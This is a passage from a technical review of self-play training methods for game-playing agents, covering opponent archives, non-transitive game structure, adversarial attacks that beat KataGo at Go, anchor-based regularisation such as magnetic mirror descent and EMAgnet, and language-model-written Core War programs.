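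Gavin and Bronz's rule is a stricter version because a new snapshot has to do well against the whole opposing pool. This keeps out near-copies that are no better than their predecessors and specialists that beat one strong opponent but lose to the rest, the kind of agent AlphaStar trained as exploiters.

*Global progress in competitive co-evolution* tested pruning on simulated robots, with predators evolving to catch prey. One method kept the best robot of every generation. Another, MaxSolve*, limited the archive to 25,000 robots by removing a robot if another's average results were at least as good against opponents from each of ten phases of the run. Both methods drew ten random opponents from the archive for each generation and used the same amount of computation. Each run lasted 75 billion steps, so the full archive probably grew to at least 90,000 robots.

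The researchers scored predators from 0 (never caught the prey) to 1 (caught it instantly). The best predators averaged 0.28 with the full archive and 0.34 with the pruned one. The difference was not significant, so discarding most of the archive had no clear effect. A third method split the same computation among ten separate populations that shared one archive. Its predators averaged 0.42, significantly better than those trained with a single population's full archive. In this experiment, adding opponents from other populations helped more than carefully selecting past opponents from one population.

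### Why games look like spinning tops

The number of snapshots a learner needs depends on how many strategies at its level can beat one another in cycles. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, argue that the number of such strategies changes with skill. They picture a game's strategies as a spinning top, where height is strength and width is the amount of cycling among strategies of similar strength. The bottom is narrow because there are few ways to lose to everybody. The middle is wide because players of middling skill have many styles, each with its own strengths and weaknesses. The top is narrow because the best players have few weaknesses left to exploit.

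The argument includes a proof that long cycles exist. If each player can make enough harmless moves to spell out an identity number before the game is decided, both players can look up the two numbers in a table that lists who should win, then play to produce that result. This makes any pattern of wins and losses among the strategies possible, including one long cycle. If each player can send n bits, the game has a cycle of at least 2ⁿ strategies, rounded down. Tic-tac-toe allows 5.58 bits, enough for 47 strategies, and Go allows at least 1,000 bits.

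No sensible player would use these strategies, since half of the plan is to lose on purpose. The proof shows that a game like Go can contain huge cycles somewhere below the highest level of skill. It does not show that the whole game is shaped like a spinning top, or that a learner would run into those cycles.

Czarnecki and colleagues looked for this shape by building about 1,000 agents for each of several games, including Connect Four and small versions of Go and Hex. They varied how far ahead the agents searched and included some that tried to lose. They then found the Nash mixture of all the agents, grouped those with weight in it as the first *Nash cluster*, removed them, and repeated the process with the rest. The clusters were small among the strongest and weakest agents and largest in between.

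Blotto, a game where players divide a fixed number of units among several fields, did not have this shape. Its clusters kept growing with skill, because a strong player has to choose unpredictably among more and more allocations. Kuhn poker, a three-card game, looked similar. The narrow top may therefore be less typical of games in which good play depends on hiding one's intentions.

Later work has found supporting evidence in games between people. *JiangJun* (2023) reports a spinning-top shape in online games of Xiangqi, or Chinese chess.

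### How many are enough, and when they stop helping

Czarnecki and colleagues worked out how large a population must be to keep improving in an idealised game made of layers, in which every strategy beats everything in the layers below. Suppose the learner keeps a fixed number of strategies and repeatedly replaces one with a new strategy that beats them all. If three strategies in a layer beat one another in a circle and the population holds only one of them, the replacements can cycle through the three forever. If it holds all three, nothing in that layer beats the whole population, so the next strategy must come from a higher layer.

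To guarantee progress from the bottom of the spinning top, the population must be as large as the widest layer. Once the population includes a strategy above that layer, it needs to be only as large as the highest layer it has reached. An agent that starts by imitating people, as AlphaStar did, may therefore need fewer snapshots than one that starts from random play. There is no simple way to find the size of the widest layer without searching the entire game.

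Czarnecki and colleagues started each population with the weakest agents and repeatedly replaced its oldest member with the weakest agent that beat the population on average. Small populations got stuck in cycles. Larger ones became stronger before getting stuck, and above a critical size, almost all reached the best strategies. In the Disc game, where strategies are points in a circle and each beats those up to half a turn away in one direction, populations of every size cycled. In a game with no cycles, a population of one was enough.

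*Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) repeated the test with data from real chess games. Larger Nash clusters generally required larger populations, but the smallest population that worked did not always match the size of the largest cluster. One reason is that real games don't separate cleanly into layers. A Nash cluster as a whole at least breaks even against any weaker cluster, but one of its members can still lose to a specialist in a weaker cluster.

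In a perfectly layered game, a snapshot stops being useful as an opponent once the learner has moved to a higher layer, because every strategy there beats it. Similarly, when OpenAI Five was improving quickly, its old snapshots soon had very low quality scores and were no longer picked as opponents, but it played against a much wider range of past snapshots when progress slowed. This suggests setting the window by how fast the learner is improving rather than fixing the number of snapshots.

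However, the layers describe strategies, and a neural network can fall back to a lower layer by forgetting. Old snapshots are therefore still worth keeping for occasional test games, like those AlphaStar's league played to re-estimate its win rates.

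## What weaknesses can an archive leave untouched?

Test games against old snapshots can show that an agent has forgotten how to beat an earlier version, but not how it would do against an unfamiliar opponent. The snapshots usually all come from the same training run, so the archive contains only strategies that the run has already produced. An agent can beat every snapshot and still lose every game to an opponent whose strategy none of them used.

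### Three kinds of progress

A new agent can only be better than its ancestors against some particular set of opponents. Miconi (2007), in *The Road to Everywhere*, a thesis on artificial evolution, argues that researchers often leave this set unstated and so confuse three kinds of progress:

- *Local progress* means that new agents do better than their ancestors against the current opponents.
- *Historical progress* means that they do better against all the opponents met so far in training.
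- *Global progress* means that they do better against all possible opponents.

Self-play against only the latest agent rewards only local progress, which is improvement against the current opponent. An archive adds past opponents to training, so it also rewards historical progress, which is improvement against those earlier opponents, although the learner may still fail to achieve it. No archive can directly reward global progress, which is improvement against all possible opponents, because it can't include opponents that nobody has found yet.

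Suppose a training run produces agents A1 to A4, each of which beats all the earlier ones, and another agent, X, comes from outside the run. The table gives the row agent's score, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss.

| | A1 | A2 | A3 | A4 | X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| A2 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| A3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| A4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| X | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

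A4 has a perfect record against its ancestors, yet its exploitability is 1, the highest possible. Reweighting the archive doesn't help. Nash weighting puts all the weight on A4, equal weighting gives A4 easy opponents, and prioritized fictitious self-play (PFSP) stops choosing the ancestors because A4 always beats them. If X joined the archive, A2 would regain weight because it beats X, and the Nash weights would be one third each for A2, A4 and X.

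A run can even make historical progress while declining globally. If there were three outsiders with the same results as X, and they tied with one another, A4 would win three of its six match-ups with the other agents and A2 would win four. A4 would then have a lower average score than A2, even though it does better against the archive. This may explain Nolfi and Floreano's mixed results with a hall of fame.

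Miconi compares judging agents by their results against their ancestors to testing an image classifier on the pictures it was trained on. A large improvement on familiar examples is some evidence of wider ability, but a small one may mean nothing. A fair test needs opponents that weren't used in training.

Ficici, one of the inventors of the Nash memory, proved a partial exception. Miconi explains that if the archive discards nothing and the champion is always the Nash mixture of everything in it, a replaced champion can never return, although it could if champions were chosen by average score. The champion here is the whole mixture, so a single strategy such as rock can still drop out of it and come back later. The new champion may also be easier to exploit than the old one, as in the earlier example where scissors won 5 points against paper.

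### When every result is the same

Archives can also lead to disengagement, where results are too one-sided to separate better players from worse ones. Cartlidge distinguishes full disengagement, where no current opponent could reveal a difference between the players, from a milder form, where some opponents could but the players happened not to meet them. An agent that plays only a small sample of its archive can have the milder problem even if the archive contains such opponents.

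Very old snapshots cause disengagement because almost any later agent beats them. Suppose two versions of a learner win 55 and 50 per cent of their games against recent snapshots, and both win every game against snapshots from the first day. If nine tenths of the archive dates from the first day and the learner samples it evenly, the two versions win 95.5 and 95 per cent overall. The five-point difference shrinks to half a point because nine games in ten don't show which version is better. If winning is the only reward, those games also provide no signal for choosing between actions.

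The signal returns if the learner gets bad enough to lose some of these games. But if the snapshot is very weak, the learner may get much worse before that happens.

One remedy is to measure how well each player did instead of only who won. Miconi and Channon evolved two populations of simulated creatures that competed to grab a box. When the algorithm counted only wins and losses, one population learned to beat every member of the other, and the two disengaged. They fixed this by pitting two creatures from the same population against the same opponent and comparing their scores. Even if both lost, the one that lost less badly counted as the winner. This method works only in games with a graded score, and it may encourage players to pursue a bigger margin over a safer win.

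Other remedies make opponents less overwhelming. Rosin's "phantom parasite" slightly reduces the score of any player that beats everyone, so that it has no advantage over a player that loses once. Cartlidge's method penalises opponents for winning too often. PFSP has a similar effect when it favours opponents near the learner's own level.

A beginner facing an expert loses whatever it does. Old snapshots of the expert help because the beginner can play a weak version first and then stronger ones. Researchers used this method to train attackers against KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time.

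### How a weak player beat KataGo

KataGo became superhuman through self-play, without an archive of past opponents. Its network learns from a sliding window of recent games, which by mid-2022 held about 68 million of the 2.9 billion training examples KataGo had produced.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues froze KataGo and trained a separate network to beat it. The attacker could use KataGo's network to predict its replies, but during a game it could only make legal moves. It started with random play against an early KataGo snapshot. Whenever it won often enough, it moved on to a later snapshot or one that searched further ahead. KataGo's developers had published its whole training history, so anyone attacking it could use the snapshots.

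The first attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9 per cent of games when KataGo played without search, and its training took 0.13 per cent as much computation as KataGo's. After the researchers added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, the attacker lost all 1,000 games.

Researchers repeated the attack against a patched version of KataGo and found a different weakness. The new attacker got KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured the ring. KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

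The program's search is measured in *visits*, roughly the number of positions it examines before each move. The ring attack, known as the *cyclic attack*, won 97 per cent of games against the original KataGo at 4,096 visits. At that setting, KataGo is much stronger than the best humans. The attack still won 72 per cent of 50 games at 10 million visits, which can take over an hour per move. Training the attacker took about 14 per cent as much computation as training KataGo.

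The attacker beats KataGo, and KataGo beats amateurs, but the attacker is a poor Go player and loses to amateurs. KataGo's training history has a pattern similar to the one in the payoff table above. The attack that beat the latest network also worked well against a snapshot from about a quarter of the way through training, but not against a much earlier one.

The weakness extends beyond one network and one computer-trained attacker. A Go expert on the research team learned the attack from the game records and, without computer help, beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90 per cent of games. Wang and colleagues also cite work by Timbers and colleagues, whose attacker beat a copy of AlphaZero in 90 per cent of games without search and 65 per cent with 800 visits.

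KataGo's defeat shows that an agent's success against itself can hide a serious weakness. It doesn't test whether an archive would help, since KataGo didn't train against one. Adding earlier versions of KataGo as opponents probably wouldn't have been enough to expose the weakness. As far as the researchers knew, nobody had exploited it before, so there is little reason to think an earlier KataGo would have used the attack.

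### Training against past attackers

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began to defend it against cyclic attacks by starting 0.08 per cent of its self-play games from positions in which one was under way. They later added more positions. This gave KataGo practice in dangerous situations, but it still played both sides of each game.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence and two others. They trained KataGo directly against attackers for nine rounds. Separately, they replaced its convolutional network, which builds up a representation of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The table gives the attackers' win rates, with KataGo's visits in brackets where known, and includes an earlier test by Wang and colleagues on the May 2023 version.

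| Program | Training added to ordinary self-play | Earlier attacker wins | New attacker wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | Positions from the first cyclic attack | 0% (32) | 47% (4,096) |
| KataGo, December 2023 | More cyclic positions | 0% | 65% (4,096) |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Positions from two later attacks | 3% (4,096) | 75% (4,096) |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Games against nine successive attackers | A few per cent | 59% (4,096) |
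| Vision transformer | None | 2.5% (512) | 78% (65,536) |

Every program resisted the earlier attackers but lost many games to a new one. For the May 2024 version of KataGo, the researchers trained an existing attacker for another 293 GPU-days, compared with about 41,500 for KataGo itself. Including its earlier training, the attacker's total was only 9 per cent of KataGo's.

The nine-round experiment is the closest to an archive of opponents. In each round, the researchers trained KataGo to resist the latest attacker, then trained that attacker further to beat the improved KataGo. KataGo played 18 per cent of its games against a frozen copy of the latest attacker and the rest against itself. It played no new games against older attackers, but its training window was large enough to keep the games from all previous rounds. Tseng and colleagues hadn't planned this, but they think it probably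 helped KataGo retain its earlier defences.

The stored games therefore served as an archive of past attackers rather than past versions of the program. They helped the final program beat all the earlier attackers, but the next new attacker in the series still won 59 per cent of games at 4,096 visits and 42 per cent at 65,536.

The researchers also trained an attacker outside this series. It started from an early attacker that had not yet learned the cyclic strategy, and it never played against the intermediate versions of KataGo. Its training took less than 5 per cent of the computation used to train the final KataGo, yet it won 81 per cent of games against that version at 512 visits. At 4,096 visits, it won only 4 per cent, so the nine rounds made KataGo harder to attack when it searched more. They also seem to have weakened KataGo's ordinary play, as the original version won 66 per cent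 of its games against the final one at 4,096 visits.

All the attackers in the series used rings of stones, but the size and position of the rings varied, as did the stones inside them. A human can use much the same defence against each by capturing the stones inside the ring before the attacker completes the capture. In a comment on *Beyond the Board Exploring AI Robustness Through Go*, KataGo's developer similarly describes the outside attacker's strategy as another cyclic attack. KataGo seems to have learned to resist particular versions without learning the general defence.

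More variety might have helped, but each attacker was a further-trained copy of the one before, so a longer series might have produced more variations on the same idea. It would also have taken a lot of computation, since training the attackers took 18 times as much as training the defences.

The vision transformer was trained from scratch by self-play, without past attackers or an archive. Its failure suggests that convolutional networks are not the cause of the weakness. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) tested a program that combines convolutional and transformer networks. Tseng and colleagues describe that program as more robust but still vulnerable. They suspect that self-play is part of the cause, because an opponent with the same strength and way of thinking gives a program little reason to explore. They suggest policy-space response oracles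 (PSRO) as a possible remedy, but none of these experiments tested PSRO or a league on Go.

### Adding opponents that play differently

Supporters of larger populations can reply that these failures come from too little variety, and that training should reward new strategies as well as strong ones. Balduzzi and colleagues, in their 2019 paper on open-ended learning, proposed a measure called *effective diversity*:

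sum over all pairs i, j of pᵢ × pⱼ × max(score of i against j, 0)

Here pᵢ is agent i's Nash weight. The measure is high when agents with substantial Nash weight beat one another in different ways. For A1 to A4 in the payoff table, it is zero, because A4 has all the weight and only ties with itself. Adding X raises the measure to one third. Adding a copy of X that ties with X leaves it unchanged, because the two share X's original weight.

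Balduzzi and colleagues turned this idea into a version of PSRO called *rectified Nash*. Each agent with positive weight in the Nash mixture gets a successor, which trains only against the members of that mixture that the original agent beats or ties with. The successor can build on the original's strengths without fixing its weaknesses, so the population keeps its specialists. In the unit-dividing game Blotto and a continuous variant, the resulting populations outperformed those from self-play, fictitious play and ordinary PSRO with Nash weights.

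But encouraging specialists can also prevent training from finding a better all-round strategy. Suppose an archive contains rock, paper and scissors, and a fourth move would score 0.3 against each of them. Ordinary PSRO would add the fourth move because it beats all three. Under rectified Nash, rock's successor trains only against rock and scissors. Rock averages 0.5 against those two and the fourth move only 0.3, so the best response is still rock. The same happens for paper and scissors, so the method never adds the fourth move.

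Evidence also supports training against opponents from outside an agent's own history. Sharing an archive among separate populations produced better simulated predators. Exploiters helped AlphaStar's main agent more than its own past versions did, though extra computation may explain part of the difference. These opponents widened the range of strategies in training, but neither experiment tested whether a newly trained attacker could still find a severe weakness.

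The Go attacks suggest that starting points matter too. Tseng and colleagues trained another attacker from the early version that had not learned the cyclic strategy. It learned a new trick in which KataGo gave away two stones and then couldn't recapture because the rules forbid repeating a position. This attacker won 91 per cent of games at 512 visits against the December 2023 version. But the outside attacker in the nine-round experiment began from the same early version and still ended up with a cyclic attack, so changing the starting point doesn't always produce a different strategy.

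Searching for difficult situations can take less computation than training new opponents. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that searches for varied game settings in which an existing agent fails, without training another network. The agent could then practise from those settings, as in KataGo's first defence, although that defence also shows how narrowly an agent may learn from them.

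Effective diversity can also fail to count a promising strategy that is still weak. A half-trained attacker that loses every game to KataGo would have no Nash weight and so add nothing to the measure, even if more training would make it unbeatable. Wang and colleagues got their attacker past this stage by training it against older, weaker snapshots of KataGo.

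## Do archives work better than simpler ways of steadying training?

An archive requires storage, matchmaking and extra games, and it can still leave an agent vulnerable to an unfamiliar strategy. A simpler method trains the agent only against its latest version and penalises it for moving away from a reference policy. In the largest comparison so far, well-tuned agents trained this way did at least as well as neural fictitious self-play and policy-space response oracles (PSRO). That comparison did not include leagues or prioritized fictitious self-play (PFSP), and PFSP has since done better in direct matches in a fighting game.

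### How an anchor stops the spiral

Magnetic mirror descent comes from Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria, and Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*. At each step, the learner moves to the policy with the highest value of

expected score − α × distance from the magnet − (1/η) × distance from the current policy

where the magnet is the anchor. A larger α strengthens the magnet's pull, and a larger η allows bigger steps.

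Suppose a learner in rock-paper-scissors plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. Against this policy, rock scores 0 on average, paper 0.25 and scissors −0.25, so the policy's exploitability is 0.25. The magnet is the policy that plays each move equally often, and α and η are both 0.5. The table shows the learner's next policy when the update includes only some of the terms.

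| Terms in the update | Next policy: rock, paper, scissors | Exploitability | If repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score only | 0%, 100%, 0% | 1 | Jumps from move to move |
| Score and distance from current policy | 50%, 28%, 22% | 0.28 | Spirals outwards |
| Score and distance from magnet | 31%, 51%, 19% | 0.20 | Keeps circling |
| All three | 46%, 29%, 24% | 0.22 | Settles on the even mixture |

Using the score term alone gives the best response. Adding a penalty for distance from the current policy makes the step smaller, but exploitability still rises. The magnet counters the spiral by pulling the policy back towards the even mixture. At this setting, the magnet isn't enough without the distance penalty, because a learner with no limit on its step size overshoots that mixture every time.

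With all three terms, each move's new probability is proportional to

[current probability × (magnet's probability)^(αη) × e^(η × score)]^(1/(1 + αη))

Sokota and colleagues proved that this update converges when the magnet is fixed and the steps are small enough. In rock-paper-scissors, η must be no larger than α. The distance to the final policy then shrinks by a factor of at least 1 + αη per step, or 1.25 in the example. The newest policy is the solution, so this method doesn't need to store a mixture of old agents the way fictitious play and PSRO do.

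### Fixed, replaced and slowly moving anchors

In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, the even mixture is also the Nash equilibrium, so the magnet pulls the learner toward the equilibrium. If a win with rock is worth 2 points instead, the equilibrium becomes one quarter rock, one half paper and one quarter scissors. With an even magnet and α at 0.5, the learner settles at 34 per cent rock, 44 per cent paper and 22 per cent scissors, and an opponent who always shows paper wins 0.12 points per game. Reducing α to 0.1 cuts this to 0.03. *NashDreamer* (2026) notes that a fixed magnet with a constant pull leads to a *quantal response equilibrium*, a compromise between good play and the magnet, so exploitability stays above zero.

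One solution is to weaken the pull gradually. Another is to move the anchor. *From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games* (2020) showed that certain changes to the reward make learning converge to a slightly shifted equilibrium, and described how to recover the original one. *Regularised Nash dynamics*, the method behind DeepMind's Stratego program DeepNash, builds on this idea and repeats three steps:

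1. Charge each player for choosing a move more often than the anchor does, and pay the same amount to the opponent, so that the game stays zero-sum.
2. Train until the policies stop changing.
3. Make the resulting policies the new anchor.

In the two-point example, with the penalty again at 0.5, exploitability falls to 0.12 after the first round, 0.07 after the second and 0.05 after the third. The bias disappears in the long run because an anchor at equilibrium doesn't pull the learner away from it.

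Stratego is a board game in which each player hides the identities of 40 pieces. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022) reports that the program DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked matches on the games site Gravon and reached third place in its all-time ranking. DeepNash trained without human games or an archive of opponents. Perolat and colleagues describe training against past versions as a helpful trick that is hard to tune and lacks theoretical foundations. That criticism applies more to many practical methods than to fictitious play or double oracle, which have convergence proofs. DeepNash shows that a program can reach expert level without an archive, but the researchers didn't train a version with one for comparison.

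Maidment, Lanier and colleagues (2026), in *EMAgnet*, move the anchor a little after every update instead of replacing it from time to time:

anchor's weights ← (1 − τ) × anchor's weights + τ × learner's weights

The "weights" are the numbers inside the two neural networks. Because τ is small, the anchor trails behind the learner as a blend of the learner's earlier networks. The anchor moves because an even mixture of moves would pull the learner towards all of them, including moves that are always bad. A trailing anchor stops pulling towards those bad moves once the learner has dropped them.

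Maidment and colleagues tested this in three small games: a biased rock-paper-scissors, a four-card version of the bidding game Goofspiel, and Kuhn poker. They also made two harder versions of each. In the forfeit versions, players can choose an extra move that gives a worse result than any in the normal game. In the navigation versions, players must walk across a grid to make each move, and they forfeit if they don't arrive in time. The table gives average exploitability over 24 seeds. The even-anchor column shows the better of two schedules for weakening the pull.

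| Game | Even anchor | EMAgnet, learner | EMAgnet, anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 0.240 | 0.314 | 0.249 |
| Goofspiel | 0.031 | 0.015 | 0.007 |
| Kuhn poker | 0.022 | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| Rock-paper-scissors with forfeit | 0.338 | 0.275 | 0.201 |
| Goofspiel with forfeit | 0.030 | 0.021 | 0.017 |
| Kuhn poker with forfeit | 0.022 | 0.011 | 0.009 |
| Rock-paper-scissors with navigation | 0.367 | 0.281 | 0.179 |
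| Goofspiel with navigation | 0.429 | 0.280 | 0.105 |
| Kuhn poker with navigation | 0.044 | 0.032 | 0.032 |

The differences in the first row are not statistically significant. In each of the other eight games, EMAgnet's learner or its anchor was significantly less exploitable than the even-anchor agents. The anchor, which is the averaged network, often did better than the learner, so it may be the better one to deploy. Six of the nine games were designed to contain bad moves, and an even anchor should work least well in such games. The comparison did not include any method with an archive.

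A moving anchor can also be too old. *GARIP* (Savcı, 2026) compared a trailing average with an anchor that was replaced every 200 updates. Both were 100 updates behind the learner on average, but the replaced anchor fell 200 behind just before each replacement. Training collapsed into an exploitable policy in 10 of 40 runs with the replaced anchor and in none of 40 with the trailing average. When the two anchors had the same maximum lag, training collapsed about equally often with each.

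Savcı also tested each kind of anchor with two training opponents, the current policy and an averaged past policy. Newly trained opponents did about equally well against all four combinations, and the differences were smaller than the variation between seeds. Training against the past policy therefore had no detectable benefit once the learner had an anchor. But the past opponent was a single averaged network, so this doesn't test an archive of separate snapshots.

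### AlphaStar's human anchor

AlphaStar used both remedies, training its agents in the league and penalizing them throughout for moving away from the network that imitated human players. In a small experiment where training was half self-play and half PFSP, Vinyals and colleagues measured what each use of human data added.

| Use of human data | Elo |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only, with no reinforcement learning | 936 |
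| Reinforcement learning that starts from the imitation network | 1,020 |
| Penalty for leaving the imitation policy added | 1,400 |
| Rewards for following sampled human strategies added | 1,540 |

The penalty for straying from human play raised Elo by 380 points, compared with 284 for exploiters and 21 for mixing prioritized fictitious self-play (PFSP) into self-play. The size of each gain depends on the order in which the researchers added the parts, but anchoring the agent to human play clearly helped a great deal.

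The penalty probably helped for a different reason than the magnet did in rock-paper-scissors. Building and using flying units in StarCraft takes a precise sequence of thousands of steps, which an agent is very unlikely to find by chance. The penalty kept such strategies in use while the agent learned to win with them. It apparently didn't prevent forgetting by itself, though, so in this experiment the penalty mainly made the agent stronger, while the archive mainly preserved its old skills.

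### Seven thousand training runs

Most researchers had assumed that ordinary policy-gradient methods fail in games with hidden information without help from game theory. Rudolph and colleagues suspected that the methods had failed because earlier researchers tuned them badly. They compared seven algorithms on Liar's Dice and on two versions each of tic-tac-toe and 3×3 Hex in which players can't see each other's moves. Each game has between 6 and 27 million distinct situations in which a player must act, compared with 936 in Leduc hold'em. The researchers wrote software that could still calculate exact exploitability in under two minutes.

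The first round of experiments covered 50 settings for each algorithm in each game, with three seeds per setting, totaling 5,250 runs. The second round reran the five best settings for each algorithm in each game with ten new seeds, adding 1,750 runs. Every run lasted 10 million steps.

| Algorithm | What steadies it | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, PPG and magnetic mirror descent | A bonus for unpredictable play and a limit on step size | Lowest overall, and about equal |
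| Regularised Nash dynamics | A periodically replaced anchor | Close in a few cases, usually worse |
| Neural fictitious self-play | An average of past behaviour | Close in a few cases, usually worse |
| PSRO | An archive with calculated weights | Mostly far behind |
| ESCHER | Minimising regret at each decision | Far behind in every game |

PPO and PPG are standard policy-gradient algorithms. Their bonus for unpredictable play, called an *entropy bonus*, has much the same effect as an even magnet. The bonus worked best with a coefficient between 0.05 and 0.2, but popular software libraries set it between 0 and 0.01. This gap supports the suspicion about tuning. Older papers that reported beating PPO at its default settings may therefore have overstated the value of their methods.

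PSRO sometimes solved the standard version of hidden Hex, where the first player has a strategy that always wins, but it did badly elsewhere. In the standard version of hidden tic-tac-toe, half of its settings gave an exploitability of at least 0.99, where 1 is the worst possible, and nine tenths gave more than 0.78. Training each archived policy on about 20 times as many games made the results worse, perhaps because fewer policies could then be trained within the 10 million steps.

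An anchor alone doesn't explain the result, since regularised Nash dynamics has one and usually lost too. The learners also differed. Neural fictitious self-play and PSRO trained their best responses with DQN, which estimates the value of each action, while the three winners adjusted their policies directly. PSRO might have done better with well-tuned PPO for its best responses.

Part of the problem is that fictitious play averages slowly, no matter how good the learner is. When the researchers ran it with exact calculations instead of neural networks, its exploitability after 512 rounds was still 0.10 in the standard version of hidden tic-tac-toe and 0.29 in the other version. The best exact methods got below 0.001 in both.

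Rudolph and colleagues acknowledge several limits to their results. Four of the five games are alike, and the researchers tested only the original versions of neural fictitious self-play and PSRO, although dozens of variants exist. They searched for settings near the defaults, so they could have missed good ones further away. Preliminary tests also suggested that every algorithm would have kept improving after 10 million steps.

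Researchers have since developed both approaches further. *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2026) reports lower exploitability than other versions of PSRO, but in small games such as Kuhn and Leduc poker. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a policy-gradient method with over 15 per cent lower exploitability than PPO, PPG and magnetic mirror descent, in games thousands of times larger than Leduc hold'em.

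Latest-only self-play has also worked in a much larger game, Generals.io, an online strategy game in which players expand across a map, build up armies and see only the area near their own territory. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent with PPO and an entropy bonus for seven days on four graphics processors, without ever playing it against a past version of itself. The agent came first in ten weekly rankings in a row and beat the two strongest human players by 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18. The researchers deployed a version that used a running average of the network's weights, which consistently played better than the latest network. They didn't test an archive, which might have made the agent stronger or harder to exploit.

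### A fighting game where the archive won its matches

An experiment in the fighting game FootsiesGym is a closer test of what an archive adds. McDonald and colleagues trained agents for 25 million steps with four methods: PPO with a constant entropy bonus, PPO with a bonus that faded to zero, EMAgnet and PFSP. The PFSP agents played 80 per cent of their games against their current selves and the rest against an archive of up to 16 snapshots. Their other settings matched those of the PPO agents with the fading bonus, so the archive was the only listed difference between the two groups.

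As the section on AlphaStar described, PFSP came out ahead in direct matches but was not significantly harder to exploit than PPO. Each pair of methods played 2,400 games. To measure exploitability, the researchers trained three new opponents against each of a method's five agents, or 15 per method.

PFSP held up better than EMAgnet against these trained opponents. The differences in win rate (p = 0.048) and draw rate (p = 0.045) were significant after correction for multiple comparisons, though both values are only just below the usual cut-off of 0.05. EMAgnet also had a learning rate ten times that of the other methods and a much smaller entropy bonus, so the anchor may not be the cause of the gap. All three researchers had also worked on EMAgnet, so it is unlikely that they set out to make it look bad.

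Rewarding unpredictability also has a drawback in this game. One special attack requires a player to hold the attack button for 15 consecutive steps, and random play produces the full sequence about 0.001 per cent of the time. Hardly any agents learned it. PPO with the constant bonus used it briefly, then stopped. McDonald and colleagues suggest that a stronger entropy bonus could make such moves even harder to learn. AlphaStar's human anchor should have the opposite effect, because it pulls the agent towards long sequences that people already use.

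### Winning matches and resisting exploitation

An agent can win more matches than its rivals without being harder to exploit. In rock-paper-scissors, always showing paper wins an average of 0.25 points per game against the policy that shows rock half the time. Yet its exploitability is 1, compared with 0.25 for the policy it beats. The even mixture can't be exploited, but it only breaks even against both. In FootsiesGym, EMAgnet likewise beat both versions of PPO in direct matches but did worst against the trained opponents.

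PFSP may have won its matches because the rival agents played much like snapshots it had already practised against. A newly trained opponent can look for a strategy that none of those agents uses. It is also possible that PFSP was harder to exploit but the experiment was too small to detect the difference. Five seeds per method can't establish that two methods are equal, and the measured exploitability is only a lower bound on the true value.

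Rudolph and colleagues measured exploitability exactly and did far more runs, so their evidence about it is stronger. Low exploitability also rules out serious forgetting, because no ancestor can win more than a worst-case opponent. For a two-player zero-sum game of similar size, a well-tuned entropy bonus is therefore a better starting point than the original PSRO or neural fictitious self-play. Their results are less informative about PFSP, which only adds some older opponents to a policy-gradient learner's self-play games.

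Neither study included exploiters or games with more than two players, and neither measured how well agents did against their own earlier versions as training went on. The most useful missing experiment would combine the two designs by training the same well-tuned PPO learner with and without an archive in games where researchers can calculate exploitability exactly.

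## Do archives steady agents built from language models?

*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) came close to testing the same learner with and without an archive. The researchers had a language model write programs that fight one another, and varied how many earlier winners each new program had to face. A longer archive greatly reduced cycling, but programs that trained against only the latest winner also got better at beating unfamiliar opponents.

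Language models can take part in self-play in two ways. In *Digital Red Queen*, the model writes and revises programs, and its weights never change. The program is the agent, and a snapshot is a saved file of code. In other projects the model itself is the agent, and training changes its weights. Cycling can happen in both cases, but only training can make the model itself lose skills, by overwriting them as can happen in any neural network. A model with fixed weights may still delete a useful routine when it rewrites a program.

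### Programs that fight over memory

Core War is a programming game from 1984. Players write short programs, called warriors, and the game loads them at random places in a circular memory of 8,000 cells. It then runs one instruction from each warrior in turn. Code and data share this memory, so a warrior can crash another by overwriting its code with an instruction that ends any process that runs it. Some warriors scatter these instructions around the memory, some copy themselves to many places, and some search for the enemy before they attack.

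At each step of a battle, the warriors still running share a fixed number of points. If a battle between two warriors is worth 2 points in total and one crashes halfway through, the survivor gets 1.5 points and the loser 0.5. If both last to the end, they get 1 each.

*Digital Red Queen* repeats four steps:

1. Take the last K champions as opponents. At the start, the only champion is a warrior written by a human.
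2. Ask the language model, GPT-4.1 mini, to revise existing warriors.
3. Score each revision in battles against all the chosen opponents at once, and keep revising the promising ones.
4. Freeze the best warrior as the new champion and return to step 1.

The search algorithm sorts warriors by how many processes they start and how much memory they use, and keeps the best of each kind. When the researchers kept only the single best warrior, the search did worse, especially in later rounds.

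K is the history length. When K is 1, each new warrior has to beat only the previous champion, the rule that led to cycling in rock-paper-scissors, and when K is 10, it faces up to ten past champions. Kumar and colleagues started runs from 96 different human-written warriors and measured each champion's *generality*, the share of 317 held-out human-written warriors that it beat or tied in one-on-one matches.

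### Less cycling, but progress without a long archive

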